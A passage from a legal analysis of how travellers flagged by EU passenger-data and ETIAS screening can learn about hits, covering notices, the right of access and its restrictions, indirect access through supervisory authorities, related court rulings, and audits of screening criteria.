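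Many criteria may fall outside the Act. One of its recitals excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and a classic pre-determined criterion is such a rule. If ETIAS screening counted as AI, applicants would gain more from Article 26(11), because most of that screening serves border management. But they would probably have to wait. According to Karaiskou and Vavoula, Article 111 gives the AI components of the EU's large databases until the end of 2030 to comply.

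### When officers search a flagged passenger

Suppose a reviewer at the PIU upholds the hit on the passenger from São Paulo, and customs officers in Brussels search her suitcases and find nothing. She asks why they chose her. Does anyone have to tell her that an algorithm prompted the search?

The airline cannot tell a traveller why customs officers chose to search her bags, because it does not know. The officers need a legal power to search, and national law may entitle her to know which one, but that power does not explain why they chose her. The Passenger Information Unit (PIU) can meet Article 13(1) of the Law Enforcement Directive by publishing general information on its website. Whether it owes her more depends on whether her search is a "specific case" under Article 13(2), a phrase the directive does not define. There is a good argument that it is, because the authorities have acted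 on her data and she cannot challenge that without knowing about it. Even then, the legal basis, storage period and recipients that the PIU would have to give her are much the same for everyone on her flight. Only the open-ended item, further information where necessary, could include the hit that led to the search.

Karaiskou and Vavoula derive a firmer duty to inform travellers from the PNR judgment, in which the Court of Justice held that the person concerned must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. Because people often do not know that software was involved, the scholars conclude that the authority must tell them about the automated processing when it gives its reasons, unless an exception in the LED applies. This works well for a refused ETIAS permit, which comes with a written decision, but a baggage search may produce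 no decision or statement of reasons that could include the information.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020), an earlier judgment on the automated analysis of telephone and internet data, offers better support for a duty to notify passengers individually. The Court held that authorities normally need only publish general information about the analysis. But if a person's data match the parameters and the authority identifies that person in order to look more closely, it must notify them individually as soon as this no longer endangers its work. PNR screening follows nearly the same sequence, and taken literally, the rule would cover even passengers whose hits the reviewer discarded. However, the Court was interpreting a different law, on electronic communications, and did not state the same rule in its PNR judgment. No one is clearly required to tell a passenger about a hit at the airport, and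 whether the PIU must do so afterwards is open to argument.

### Whether the authorities should disclose a hit unasked

The main argument against notifying travellers automatically is that gangs could use the notices to test the system. A courier who makes an access request must at least identify himself and ask, but automatic notices would go to every courier whom the criteria had flagged. If the Passenger Information Unit (PIU) notified everyone except people under investigation, a courier whom officers had searched and who then heard nothing could suspect that the police were still watching him. The practical burden would also be considerable, because reviewers discard most hits and most of the passengers concerned would never have noticed anything. Letters to all of them would cause some alarm over a suspicion that the PIU had already dropped.

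These objections are weaker for someone whom officers have searched and released. She already knows from the search that something drew attention, and a short notice that an automated comparison of booking data contributed to the search would not reveal the criterion. The notice need not distinguish a match in a database from a hit on a criterion. The PIU could send it some months later, when it may have revised its rules, and could vary the interval so that travellers could infer less from not having received a notice. This would fit Article 13(3), which allows delay as well as omission.

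A passenger has a right to access her data even if no one notifies her, but she is unlikely to write to a Passenger Information Unit (PIU) she has never heard of if she thinks she was searched by chance. A delayed notice would itself reduce her privacy, however. The PIU needs her name and address to send it, and in Ireland it normally deletes the record after six months. It would have to write before then, or keep the data of a person it no longer suspects for longer to notify her.

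## The right of access and the grounds for refusing it

If the passenger from São Paulo suspects that her booking led customs officers to her suitcases, she can write to the Belgian PIU, without waiting for a notice, and ask what data it holds about her. The PNR Directive requires every PIU to have a data protection officer whom passengers can contact about any use of their PNR data. It also gives passengers the rights of access in an older EU decision on police data. That decision let each State choose whether to answer people directly or have a supervisory authority check on their behalf. The LED has replaced it and made a direct answer the rule.

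### What a person who asks should receive

Under Article 14 LED, the controller, here the PIU, must first confirm whether it is processing data about the person. If it is, it must give her the data and some further information. The table compares what she can get from the PIU with what she could request from the airline under Article 15 GDPR.

| Item | Article 14 LED | Article 15 GDPR |
|---|---|---|
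| Whether the controller processes her data | Yes | Yes |
| The data | Yes; a full, intelligible summary is enough | Yes, as a copy |
| Purposes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal basis | Yes | Not listed |
| Categories of data | Yes | Yes |
| Recipients or categories of recipients | Those who have received the data | Also those who will |
| Storage period, or how the controller sets it | Yes | Yes |
| Right to correction, erasure or restriction | Yes | Yes, and the right to object |
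| Right to complain to the supervisory authority | Yes, with contact details | Yes |
| Where the data came from | Any available information | The same, if not from her |
| Safeguards for transfers outside the EU | Not listed | Yes |
| Automated decisions and the logic involved | **No counterpart** | Article 15(1)(h) |
| Deadline for a reply | "Without undue delay" | One month, or three in complex cases |

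The most important difference for a flagged passenger concerns automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) GDPR requires a controller to disclose certain automated decisions and give meaningful information about the logic behind them. A passenger who asks a PIU how its software reached a result cannot rely on an equivalent provision in Article 14 LED. A State could add one, since the LED allows national law to provide stronger protection.

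If the PIU answered, under the item on recipients, that it had sent her record to Belgian customs on the morning she landed, she could infer from that alone that it had confirmed a match. The PIU might prefer to name only a category, such as "competent authorities". In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that under the GDPR the person asking can insist on being told the actual recipients unless the controller cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The wording of the LED is almost the same, but the Court has not extended that ruling to the police. If it did, a PIU that wanted to hide the match would have to justify withholding the recipient as well.

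The answer also depends on which records still exist when she asks. Under the PNR Directive, a PIU may keep a positive result only as long as necessary to inform the authorities. If a reviewer discarded the result, the PIU may keep it for as long as it keeps the booking, to avoid repeating the false match. The PIU might therefore have deleted a match that led officers to search a passenger, in which case customs may hold the only record. It might still have a discarded match for a passenger nobody stopped.

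Authorities can also avoid answering an access request by deleting the data. *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a Dutch political activist whom the Dutch police had labelled a potential terrorist in data they sent to Europol. After Europol refused his request for access, the Dutch police suggested that it delete the data as a "solution to the problem". Europol did so, although it could still retrieve them, and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that permanent erasure would have been a serious infringement. Europol has its own data protection rules, but a national police force could be tempted to do the same.

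### Whether a hit is the passenger's personal data

The right covers only personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If the hit and the rule behind it do not fit that definition, Article 14 gives the traveller no right to them, and the PIU can withhold them without invoking any of the grounds for refusal. If they do, the PIU needs one of those grounds to withhold them and must record its reasons. The Court of Justice has not settled whether they fit the definition in the case of PNR data, but three rulings on general data protection law come close, and the LED defines personal data in the same terms.

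*YS and Others* (C-141/12), from July 2014, is the judgment least favourable to the traveller. Dutch officials handling residence permits wrote an internal "minute" for each case, which set out the applicant's details and a legal analysis. Several applicants asked to see theirs. The Court held that the facts about the applicant were personal data, including any that appeared in the analysis, but that the analysis itself was not. It reasoned that an applicant can check and correct a fact such as his nationality, but not a legal argument. In its view, giving him the analysis would serve a right to see administrative documents, which is not the purpose of data protection law. The Court also held that a full summary in intelligible form satisfies the right of access, and a recital of the LED later adopted almost the same words.

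In *Nowak* (C-434/16, December 2017), the Court took a broader view. A trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked for his script. The Court ruled that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. The candidate's answers met this test, but the exam questions did not. The examiner's comments also met it, because they recorded an opinion of his performance and could affect his career.

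In May 2023, the Court held in a case about the Austrian credit agency CRIF (C-487/21) that personal data include information a controller produces by processing other data, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness.

Applied to the invented rule, under which the passenger from São Paulo scored 6, these rulings suggest the following:

| Information | Personal data? | Closest comparison |
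|---|---|---|
| Her booking record | Yes | Facts in the Dutch minute |
| The hit, and her score of 6 | Very probably | Credit assessment |
| The reviewer's opinion of her | Probably | Examiner's comments |
| Which conditions she met | Probably, but open to dispute | Between the comments and the legal analysis |
| The rule, points and threshold | No | Exam questions |

The fourth row will be the most disputed. A PIU could argue that matching a booking to a rule is like applying the law to an applicant's facts, which *YS* placed outside the right of access. The Court's reasoning weighs against that argument, because the traveller can check whether she met a condition. The right of access exists to make such checks and corrections possible. If the agency wrongly recorded her card payment as cash, she could have the entry corrected, and her score would fall from 6 to 4.

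The conclusion in the last row is better supported. A flagged passenger cannot obtain the criteria as her own data, even from a PIU that has no reason to keep them secret. One could argue that a rule applied to every passenger on a flight meets the "effect" part of the *Nowak* test because it affects her when it flags her. But exam questions affect candidates too, and the Court held that they are not the candidate's personal data.

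### The five grounds for refusing

Whatever counts as the traveller's data, Article 15(1) LED lets a State restrict her access to it through legislation, wholly or partly, on five grounds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Ground | Where it could apply | Where it hardly could |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstructing an inquiry or investigation | Customs are still investigating the agency that sold her ticket | They searched her, found nothing and closed the file |
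| Avoid prejudicing the prevention or detection of crime | The answer would show a courier that a rule still in use had caught him | The PIU replaced the rule a year ago |
| Public security | The hit is part of an inquiry into a planned attack | A routine check for drugs found none |
| National security | An intelligence service supplied a warning about her | The hit came only from a rule about smuggling |
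| Rights and freedoms of others | The file names an informant | The data are her own travel dates |

Of these grounds, a PIU would probably rely most on the risk to detecting crime, because it applies even if the passenger is not a suspect. An innocent passenger could publish the answer and so make crime harder to detect.

A refusal needs more than a valid ground. It must also meet the tests of necessity, proportionality and duration that govern restrictions on notices. The PIU therefore has to consider whether a partial answer would be enough. A refusal that was justified at first may not be justified months later, and the traveller can ask again.

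Under Article 15, the PIU must tell the passenger in writing, without undue delay, that it has refused or restricted access and why. It may omit this information if providing it would undermine one of the five purposes, but it must always tell her that she can complain to the supervisory authority or go to court. It must also record the factual or legal reasons for its decision, even if it withholds them from her, and make them available to the supervisory authority, which she can ask to check her data on her behalf.

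### Replies that neither confirm nor deny

If a PIU refuses access only to passengers whose hits it wants to protect, the refusal reveals the hit. Suppose that 100 passengers request access and ten have hits linked to investigations. If the PIU truthfully tells the other 90 that it found nothing and refuses the ten, each of the ten learns that they have a hit. To protect those hits, the PIU has to send all 100 the same reply, which neither confirms nor denies that any hit exists.

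The directive permits this, although it does not mention it. A State may restrict the right of access "wholly", and that right includes confirmation of whether the PIU processes the person's data. The PIU also need not tell the person that it has refused or why. Restricting access for the 90 with nothing to hide protects investigations of other people, and the ground concerning the detection of crime is wide enough to cover that. But those 90 lose an answer that would have done no harm in their own cases, and an assessment of proportionality has to count that loss.

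PIUs have less need of a neutral reply than a police force with a secret list of suspects, because they hold the booking of everyone on a flight from São Paulo to Brussels. Confirming to a passenger that the PIU processes her data tells her only what she could already read in the PNR Directive, so a neutral reply need not cover her entire request. The PIU could send her the booking record, the purposes, the legal basis and the storage period, and decline to comment only on the results of any comparison and on who received them.

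The PIU could also limit the neutral reply to recent flights. For example, it could decline to comment on any flight in the previous three months and answer fully about older ones. The wording would then depend only on the flight date, which the passenger already knows. This works badly for anyone still under investigation after three months, because a refusal would stand out from the full answers that other passengers receive. The PIU would have to judge whether such cases were common enough to justify a longer period for everyone.

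Many national laws do not ask for that judgment. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues studied Bulgaria, France, Germany (through the state of Hamburg), Greece and Slovenia for European Digital Rights, a network of campaigning organisations, and did most of the research in 2023 and 2024. In all five they found restrictions that were too broad or went beyond the directive:

- Hamburg excludes all data that came from the intelligence services or went to them.
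- Bulgarian law leaves out the tests of necessity and proportionality and adds "public order" as a ground without defining it.
- Greek law allows a restriction that enables the authorities to perform their duties, which could describe almost any refusal.
- Slovenian law obliges the police to refuse if an answer would reveal a covert measure, whereas the directive never requires a refusal.
- France allows access to some sensitive databases only through its supervisory authority.

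Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues wrote for an organisation that campaigns against police surveillance, and broad wording does not prove that officials use all the powers it gives them. But the wording of the Bulgarian and Greek laws still matters, because a refused applicant has to argue from it in court.

The directive is partly responsible for the blanket exclusions. Under one of its recitals, the controller should carry out "a concrete and individual examination of each case". But Article 15(2) lets States define categories of processing, as Article 13(4) does for notices. A government could argue that the article prevails over the recital and that, once PNR hits are in such a category, nobody needs to examine requests individually.

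That argument goes too far. Article 15(2) refers to processing that "may" fall under a ground, and the first paragraph's limits on necessity and duration are equally binding. If customs closed a passenger's file last year, an official cannot tell whether a restriction is still necessary without looking at it. The more natural reading is that a category tells officials which ground they may consider, but they must still decide whether it applies. French law has a similar rule for databases open to direct access. The order that sets up a police file must specify which of the five grounds can apply to it. In October 2024, the French supervisory authority, the CNIL, found that the order for the national criminal records file had not done so, and gave the controller until 31 October 2026 to comply with that and other basic duties.

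The PIU can examine a request individually and still send a standard reply. It would look at the passenger's file, decide whether it could safely say more, and send the neutral wording only if it could not. She could not tell this reply from an automatic one, but the recorded reasons would be about her, and an inspector could check them.

### Requests for documents

Since the criteria are not a passenger's personal data, she might try requesting them as a document instead. The right of access to documents belongs to the public, so applicants do not have to show any connection with the contents, and the authority should assume that what it gives to one person it gives to everyone. An authority can safely send a passenger her own booking under data protection law, even though it could never publish the booking. A general description of the screening method is no one's personal data, but an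 authority might well release it as a document.

In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German politician who later sat in the European Parliament, requested documents from iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that tested software for travellers at border crossings, including a tool meant to detect lies from their facial expressions. He had not been through the system and did not ask for data about himself. He applied under Regulation 1049/2001 on public access to EU documents to the Research Executive Agency, which managed the project's funding. The agency released some material and withheld much of the rest, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the consortium developing the software.

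In December 2021 the EU's General Court annulled part of that decision (T-158/19) because the agency had overlooked Breyer's request for papers on the project's authorisation and had withheld parts of other documents that the commercial exception did not cover. The court upheld the rest of the refusal. Breyer had argued that the public needed to debate the ethics of such technology before anyone adopted it. The court accepted that there was a public interest but thought the published research results could serve it. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

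So Breyer obtained more than a traveller tested by iBorderCtrl could have demanded as her own data, including material on how the project was run, but he did not get a full account of how the software worked. He could also argue that an overriding public interest required disclosure, in which case the commercial exception would not apply. People asking about screening criteria cannot make that argument against a refusal on grounds of public security, which no competing interest can outweigh. Frontex relied partly on that ground when it refused Musco Eklund's request about ETIAS. The EU regulation also does not apply to national offices, so someone who wanted a PIU's criteria would have to use that country's freedom of information law.

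### Requests in practice

For the Commission's review of the LED, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) gathered the experience of national authorities from January 2022 to August 2025. Authorities in 21 of the 27 Member States named access and correction among the issues raised most often in complaints. One authority said that most of its court cases concerned access, because restrictions were "rather broad" or officials interpreted them broadly, and that some prisoners could not see their own entries in the prison register.

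Another dispute concerned logs, the records of who consulted a file and when. In one Member State, a supervisory authority considered that people could ask for them, but the police sued and the court ruled that there was no such right. By contrast, the Court of Justice held in June 2023, in a GDPR case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, that a customer may learn when and why staff consulted his data, though not normally which employees did so. The difference is considerable for an air passenger, because a log showing that someone at the PIU opened her record two hours before landing would be nearly as informative as the hit.

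Nobody knows how often the police refuse access. In the five countries that Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues studied, the only regular figures were French, and they cover only requests made through the CNIL. Those requests have risen significantly since 2018, even though the police opened some files to direct requests that year. The rise may mean that more people know their rights, as the study suggests, or that more people are failing to get access from the police directly.

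For PNR data, the three countries with which this account has dealt most differ mainly in whom a passenger must ask:

| | Where to ask | What may limit the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | The PIU for its own data; the supervisory body for data that the police hold | No direct answer from the police |
| Ireland | The PIU, which provides a form | Normal deletion after six months |
| Netherlands | Customs, the PIU or the airline | Each holds only its own part |

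In Belgium, under the data protection law of 2018, people cannot ask the police for their data and must apply to the Supervisory Body for Police Information, which also oversees the PIU. The rule lists the police and their inspectorate but not the PIU, so the passenger from São Paulo should be able to write to the PIU directly. If the PIU has deleted her match after passing it to the police, however, she can seek access to the remaining record only through the supervisory body. The Court of Justice examined this system in *Ligue des droits humains v Organe de contrôle de l’information policière* (2023). According to the EDPB, the Belgian authority understands the ruling to mean that people should have direct access, but in 2025 the Brussels Court of Appeal held that only the legislature could make that change.

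The Dutch PIU received 35 access requests for PNR data in 2025, the only such count mentioned so far, and that looks very low. At the EU-wide rates of 2019, screening ten million passengers would produce about 59,000 hits and 11,000 confirmed matches. The Dutch rates may differ, and some of the 35 people were probably just curious, but even if all of them had been flagged, nearly all flagged passengers would never have asked. The low number also matters for the argument from evasion. Gangs might reconstruct a rule from many answers, but a PIU that receives 35 requests a year would have little trouble spotting a series of similar ones.

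Guidance that could settle some of these questions is late. Eight national authorities asked the EDPB for guidelines on individuals' rights under the LED, more than asked for any other topic, and three said its guidelines on access under the GDPR had been useful for police cases. The EDPB's work programme for 2026 and 2027 (EDPB, 2026) includes guidelines on access under the LED and a "possible follow-up" on the PNR judgment, but it does not appear to have adopted either. By contrast, the EDPB's *Implementation of the right of access by controllers* (2025) records that 30 supervisory authorities jointly investigated compliance with the GDPR right of access in 2024.

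According to the EDPB, the Commission had to publish its review of the LED by 6 May 2026, but it seems not to have done so by early December. *Council Gives Input for Review of Data Protection Directive* (Wahl, 2025) reports that the Council credited the directive with a significant effect on awareness, accountability and compliance, but also saw several problems. *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026), a study of practice in every Member State that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights published in September, found difficulties in understanding and complying with the rules and in supervising the police effectively. Until the Commission or the EDPB takes a position on whether Article 15(2) allows refusals without an individual examination, each PIU will follow its own national law, and a passenger who disagrees will have to persuade a national court to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

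## Checks by authorities that may see the criteria

If the PIU refuses to answer a passenger, she can ask the national supervisory authority to check on her behalf. The authority may read the data withheld from her and inspect the criteria, which she could not obtain by requesting her own data even if the PIU were willing to answer. However, an official might review her file without assessing whether the rule that flagged her is sound, or an auditor might test the rule without opening her file.

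### Indirect access

Article 17 LED applies when a controller has limited a person's rights on one of the grounds in Article 15, or on the matching grounds for notices and corrections. The person may then exercise those rights through the supervisory authority, and the controller must tell them about this option. Lawyers call this indirect access, although only the authority sees the data. The authority can demand all the personal data and any other information it needs, and it can order the controller to correct data, erase them or stop using them. It must tell the person the outcome within a reasonable period, or explain why it made no check.

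The authority's reply to the São Paulo passenger can be a single sentence. Article 17(3) requires it to tell her "at least" that it has made all necessary verifications or carried out a review, and that she may go to court. It could send her the same sentence whether it found that the PIU had deleted everything, that the PIU had handled her hit lawfully, that someone had recorded her card payment as cash, or that the PIU had kept a match it should have erased months ago. It could do so even after ordering a correction. Sending the same reply in each case protects secrets in the same way as a PIU's neutral reply.

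### A refused security clearance

In the leading case on this minimum reply, a part-time charity worker, called BA in the court papers, needed a security clearance to help set up and take down the installations for European Development Days, a 2016 event in Brussels. On 22 June 2016 the Belgian National Security Authority refused him the clearance because the data it had received showed that he had taken part in ten demonstrations between 2007 and 2016. It gave State security among its reasons. BA did not appeal.

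In February 2020 BA's lawyer asked the Supervisory Body for Police Information to identify who was processing his data and to order them to give him access. The body replied two days later that he had only indirect access, and that it would itself check the General National Data Bank, which all Belgian police services use. On 22 June 2020, four years after the refusal, it wrote that it had made the necessary verifications and that, "if necessary", the data had been amended or erased. BA could not tell from this whether the police still had the ten demonstrations on file.

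Belgian law allowed the body to add only "certain contextual information" of a kind specified by royal decree, and no such decree existed. BA and the Ligue des droits humains went to court, but a Brussels judge found that he had no jurisdiction. The Brussels Court of Appeal recognised that Belgian law provided for an action against the controller but not against the supervisory body, and that BA could not sue the police either, because the law had handed the exercise of his rights to that body. The reply was also too short for a court to tell whether the body had done its job. The appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether people must be able to sue the supervisory authority, and whether Article 17(3) was valid if it let the authority say so little.

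Advocate General Laila Medina gave her opinion, which advises the Court but does not bind it, in June 2023. According to the CJEU's press release *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-333/22* (2023), she considered direct access the general rule and indirect access the exception. Belgium had exempted all data processed by the police, which she called a blanket exemption incompatible with the directive. She also thought the authority could not always limit itself to the minimum reply.

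In November 2023, the Court of Justice agreed that indirect access is an additional guarantee for people whose direct access the law has limited, relying on the word "also" in Article 17(1). It did not rule on the Belgian exemption itself, which helps explain why the Brussels Court of Appeal could later leave it to the legislature to change the exemption.

BA won on the first question. When the authority reports the result of its check, it communicates a decision to close the procedure. That decision affects the person's legal position, so it is legally binding even if the authority found nothing wrong and changed nothing. BA can therefore ask a court to review the merits of the decision, including whether the authority checked everything it should have and whether it should have used its powers of correction.

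On the second question, the Court upheld Article 17(3) with conditions. National law may not limit every reply to the minimum. If a person needs more information to decide whether to sue, and no public interest prevents it, the law must allow the authority to tell her more. As far as possible, the law must also leave the authority some discretion to tell her, at least in brief, the result of its check and any corrective measures. The authority first holds a "confidential dialogue" with the controller and then decides what it can safely disclose. If it can disclose nothing beyond the minimum, the national court must still be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the authority's conclusion, and the reasons the controller recorded for refusing access.

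The authority could often tell the passenger from São Paulo something useful without disclosing the criteria. If it found that the PIU had recorded her payment wrongly, it could tell her that it had corrected the entry. This would reveal nothing about how the screening works, because the authority would correct a wrong entry whether or not any rule used it. Confirming that it had ordered the PIU to erase a hit would be riskier, because she would then know that there had been one.

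In *From Theory to Practice*, Vogiatzoglou, Quezada Tavárez and colleagues (2020) tested access requests to police forces and PIUs in eleven countries. They read the Belgian data protection law as sending passengers to another body, the Standing Committee R, which oversees the intelligence services. On their reading, passengers can ask only for correction, deletion or a check, and the PIU may not even mention that it holds their data. Passengers would then be unable to ask the PIU directly, which the separate rule for police data seems to allow. The committee may have this role because Belgium originally allowed PNR data to be used for intelligence, a purpose the Court struck out in 2022.

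### Secret files and the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU State. Article 8 protects private life and Article 13 guarantees an effective remedy. The court dealt with a case much like BA's long before the LED existed.

In 1979 Torsten Leander lost a job at a Swedish naval museum after a security check of secret police files, and nobody would tell him what the files contained. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1987 that keeping and using the information without letting him respond to it interfered with his private life. It still ruled for Sweden because it considered the safeguards sufficient, including the presence of members of parliament on the police board that released such information. But ten years later the Swedish government conceded that it had had no grounds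 to treat him as a security risk, and paid him compensation.

In later judgments, the court demanded more of governments. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the intelligence service held a file that described the applicant as a former member of a far-right movement. The service eventually admitted that this information concerned another man of the same name, and the court found that Romania had violated both articles. In *Haralambie v. Romania* (2009), a case about the archives of the communist secret police, the court held that the State had a positive obligation to offer an effective procedure for seeing one's file. Vogiatzoglou and colleagues conclude from these cases that refusing access deprives people of the chance to refute what the authorities have recorded.

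The European Court of Human Rights has never required full disclosure. In *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden* (2006), five people complained about the information the Swedish Security Police kept on them. The court accepted that a State may refuse full access if it legitimately fears that disclosure would make secret surveillance less effective. But it found that Sweden had no good reason to keep storing decades-old political information about four of the five. It also found a breach of Article 13, because the ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice could not issue binding decisions, and nothing showed that the data protection board used its wider powers effectively.

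A later Swedish case comes closest to the sentence that BA received. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, a public-interest law firm challenged the bulk interception of communications. The European Court of Human Rights recorded the government's admission that its signals intelligence agency had never notified anyone, because of secrecy. The government argued that this did not matter much, since anyone could ask an inspectorate to check whether the agency had intercepted their communications. A chamber of the court accepted the Swedish system in 2018. It observed that the ombudsman and the Chancellor could not bind the agency, but that their opinions "command great respect in Sweden".

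In 2021 the Grand Chamber reversed that result, partly because the inspectorate told people only that it had carried out a check and gave no reasoned decision. That is very nearly the minimum reply under Article 17(3). The EU system is more favourable in one respect, because since BA's case a person who receives the minimum reply can challenge the authority in a court that sees the file. The Strasbourg court has not said whether reasons that only a judge reads would be enough.

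### The critique of indirect access

In *Real Transparency and Real Oversight of Law Enforcement Data* (2025), legal scholars Diana Dimitrova and Paul de Hert ask whether oversight by an independent authority can entirely replace a person's own access. They find that the Strasbourg court has recently become stricter and expects the authority to be able to check both the processing and the refusal of access, and to tell the person the results. They conclude that indirect access in Belgium, France and Germany probably breaches Articles 8 and 13 of the Convention.

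The details are in an earlier article. Dimitrova and De Hert (2024), in *DPA independence and ‘indirect’ access*, set out how each country ties its authority's hands:

- In France the CNIL may disclose data only if the controller agrees that this would not harm security or defence.
- In Germany the federal data protection authority needs the approval of the police to pass on information. On security grounds, officials can also withhold information from the authority itself, and the authority has reported that they do.
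- In Belgium the supervisory body has its one permitted sentence, and if the police obtained the data from the intelligence services, Committee R makes the check instead.

Article 8(3) of the Charter requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. Dimitrova and De Hert argue that States may not limit that independence at all, or at least that the existing limits are disproportionate, because no legislator has explained how an independent check could endanger security.

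This argument is very strong on what the authority may see. Inspectors must read a file to check it, and they reveal nothing to a suspect if they keep its contents to themselves. The German restriction is therefore hard to defend. The police have a better case for limiting what the authority may tell people, because an inspector may not know that a harmless-looking date would alert someone whom another force is watching. The confidential dialogue in the BA judgment addresses this problem by making the authority listen before it discloses anything, whereas the French rule gives the controller a veto. The police could challenge a disclosure decision in court.

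The two scholars also object that some of the Belgian body's investigators come from the police. This objection is weaker, since people who have worked with police databases know where to look.

An authority with more freedom can achieve a lot. When Europol refused the Dutch activist access to his data and then deleted it, the EDPS found that the restrictions were illegal and had covered up unlawful processing. It ordered Europol to give him his data. He would probably not have got that far alone, because he would have had to prove that records Europol would not show him were unlawful.

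### Inspecting the criteria

Indirect access starts from one person's data, but the PNR Directive also provides for general supervision. The PIU's data protection officer can see all the data the unit processes and can refer unlawful processing to the national supervisory authority. The authority can inspect and audit the PIU on its own initiative. In paragraph 212 of the PNR judgment, the Court of Justice held that the officer's access must extend to the pre-determined criteria and the databases, and that the authority's inspections and audits may cover them too. A PIU therefore cannot use secrecy as a reason to withhold the criteria from the officer or the authority.

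The data protection officer can review a new rule on the day the passenger information unit (PIU) writes it. But the officer belongs to the PIU, which the Court did not regard as independent of the police, partly because police forces may second staff to it. The Court also held that the officer's later review cannot replace prior approval by an independent body when police want older records in full, because a later check cannot undo access that has already happened. The supervisory authority is independent but visits only occasionally.

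An auditor who saw the invented rule about late cash bookings could check the evidence behind it. In its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), the EDPB advises that the facts and evidence on which a PIU targets travellers must themselves be able to support a reasonable suspicion, and that an officer's subjective expectation is not enough to link a crime with air travel. The auditor could therefore ask which arrests led the PIU to choose a detour of six hours, and what happened to the people the rule flagged. He could rerun last year's records without the suitcase condition to see whether the rule still flagged the same smugglers. He could also ask when anyone last reviewed the rule. The EDPB recommends reassessing the selection of flights within the EU at least every six months, and a rule that flags individuals deserves at least as much attention.

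It is difficult to establish whether supervisory authorities carry out these checks, because public audit findings on PIU criteria are very hard to find. The Dutch PIU's data protection officer describes its criteria as carefully tested. This is some reassurance, but it comes from inside the unit and does not show what the tests measured or how many rules failed.

Secrecy does not fully explain the shortage, since authorities have published information about other inspections of police data. The EDPS announced an inspection of Europol on 12 May 2025 and spent 2 and 3 July at its headquarters in The Hague. It then published a redacted summary, the *Executive summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026). An authority could publish a similar summary for a PIU, stating how many criteria it examined, how many lacked evidence and how many the PIU withdrew, without describing any of them.

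### The two ETIAS boards

The ETIAS legislation requires some outside scrutiny when the screening rules are made. The Central Unit at Frontex must consult the ETIAS Screening Board before it defines, tests, revises or deletes a risk indicator. The Board consists of representatives of the National Units, Frontex and Europol, who know what overstaying and document fraud look like in practice. But they represent the bodies that will use the screening, so their approval is not an independent check.

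The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board provides the independent check. According to Frontex's *ETIAS/EES* page, it makes regular appraisals and issues recommendations to the Screening Board, mainly on how the processing of applications affects fundamental rights. The Screening Board may also ask for its opinion on the screening rules and indicators, particularly on privacy, data protection and discrimination. Under the ETIAS Regulation, the Guidance Board's members attend the Screening Board's meetings and can see its files, so they are among the few people outside the border authorities who should be able to read the indicators.

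Both boards only advise, so Frontex could adopt an indicator that both had opposed. The Guidance Board's influence depends partly on who sits on it. The EDPS's representative heads the team that deals with policing and border matters in its supervision unit, and the EDPS can give Frontex binding orders. If Frontex ignored a warning from the board, the EDPS would therefore already know about it and could act. The drawback is that the EDPS might have to audit an indicator on which its own representative had advised, since it must audit the Central Unit's data processing at least every three years once ETIAS is running.

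The Guidance Board has had no applications to examine, so it has been preparing for them. It has written guidance, including notes on discrimination and on judicial remedies, and in April 2026 it discussed how to evaluate the screening rules before and after their use. Evaluation before use has to rely on old records, such as past refusals at the border, which reflect any biases officers had at the time. Evaluation after use can check what National Units decided about flagged applicants, but the flagging itself raises a group's refusal rate.

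A better test would check whether people overstayed after the authorities let them in, which the Entry/Exit System records. Frontex could compare the overstaying rate of flagged applicants whom a National Unit approved with that of applicants whom the software never flagged. If the rates were the same, the indicator would be finding no risk beyond what the unit's review had already removed, and the Guidance Board would have good reason to recommend deleting it. This test is also imperfect, because refused applicants never travel, but it avoids treating refusals as proof that the indicator works.

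### The AI Act's closed register

The AI Act requires providers of most high-risk AI systems, and the public authorities that use them, to register those systems in an EU database that is largely public. Under Article 49(4), entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and the national authorities supervising such systems can access. These national authorities are data protection authorities or bodies with similar guarantees of independence.

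The entries are also shorter than public ones. They identify the provider, the system's intended purpose and the States where it is in use, but omit the description of the data it uses and its operating logic, which a public entry must contain. The authority that uses the system also leaves out the summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. An inspector who had never heard of a screening program could still learn from the register that it existed and whom to ask about it, but not why it flags people.

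Two gaps make it less useful for travellers' purposes. Many pre-determined criteria probably fall outside the Act and so will not appear. Article 49(4) also does not mention the EDPS, although the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its preparations to supervise AI in the EU's own institutions, including Frontex. The EDPS can still demand the information directly from Frontex.

### What inspectors and travellers can each detect

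An inspector who can read the criteria does not simply do the traveller's work for her. They would notice different faults, as some invented examples show:

| Fault | Inspector | Flagged traveller |
|---|---|---|
| A condition picks out people who order halal meals | Yes, on reading the rule | Only by guesswork |
| The PIU has not revised a rule for four years | Yes | No |
| A reviewer approves every hit within seconds | Yes, from the logs | No |
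| A card payment appears in the record as cash | Only if someone says so | Yes, if she sees the record |
| The file mixes her up with a namesake | Sometimes | Usually |
| Officers search her roughly or ask about her religion | Only if she complains | Yes |

Inspectors have an advantage in finding faults that repeat. Suppose a PIU's software produces 59,000 hits a year and reviewers mishandle one in a hundred. An auditor who draws 300 files at random has a 95% chance of drawing at least one mishandled file. But the chance of drawing any particular passenger's file is about one in 200, so an audit that works well for passengers in general will usually not help that passenger.

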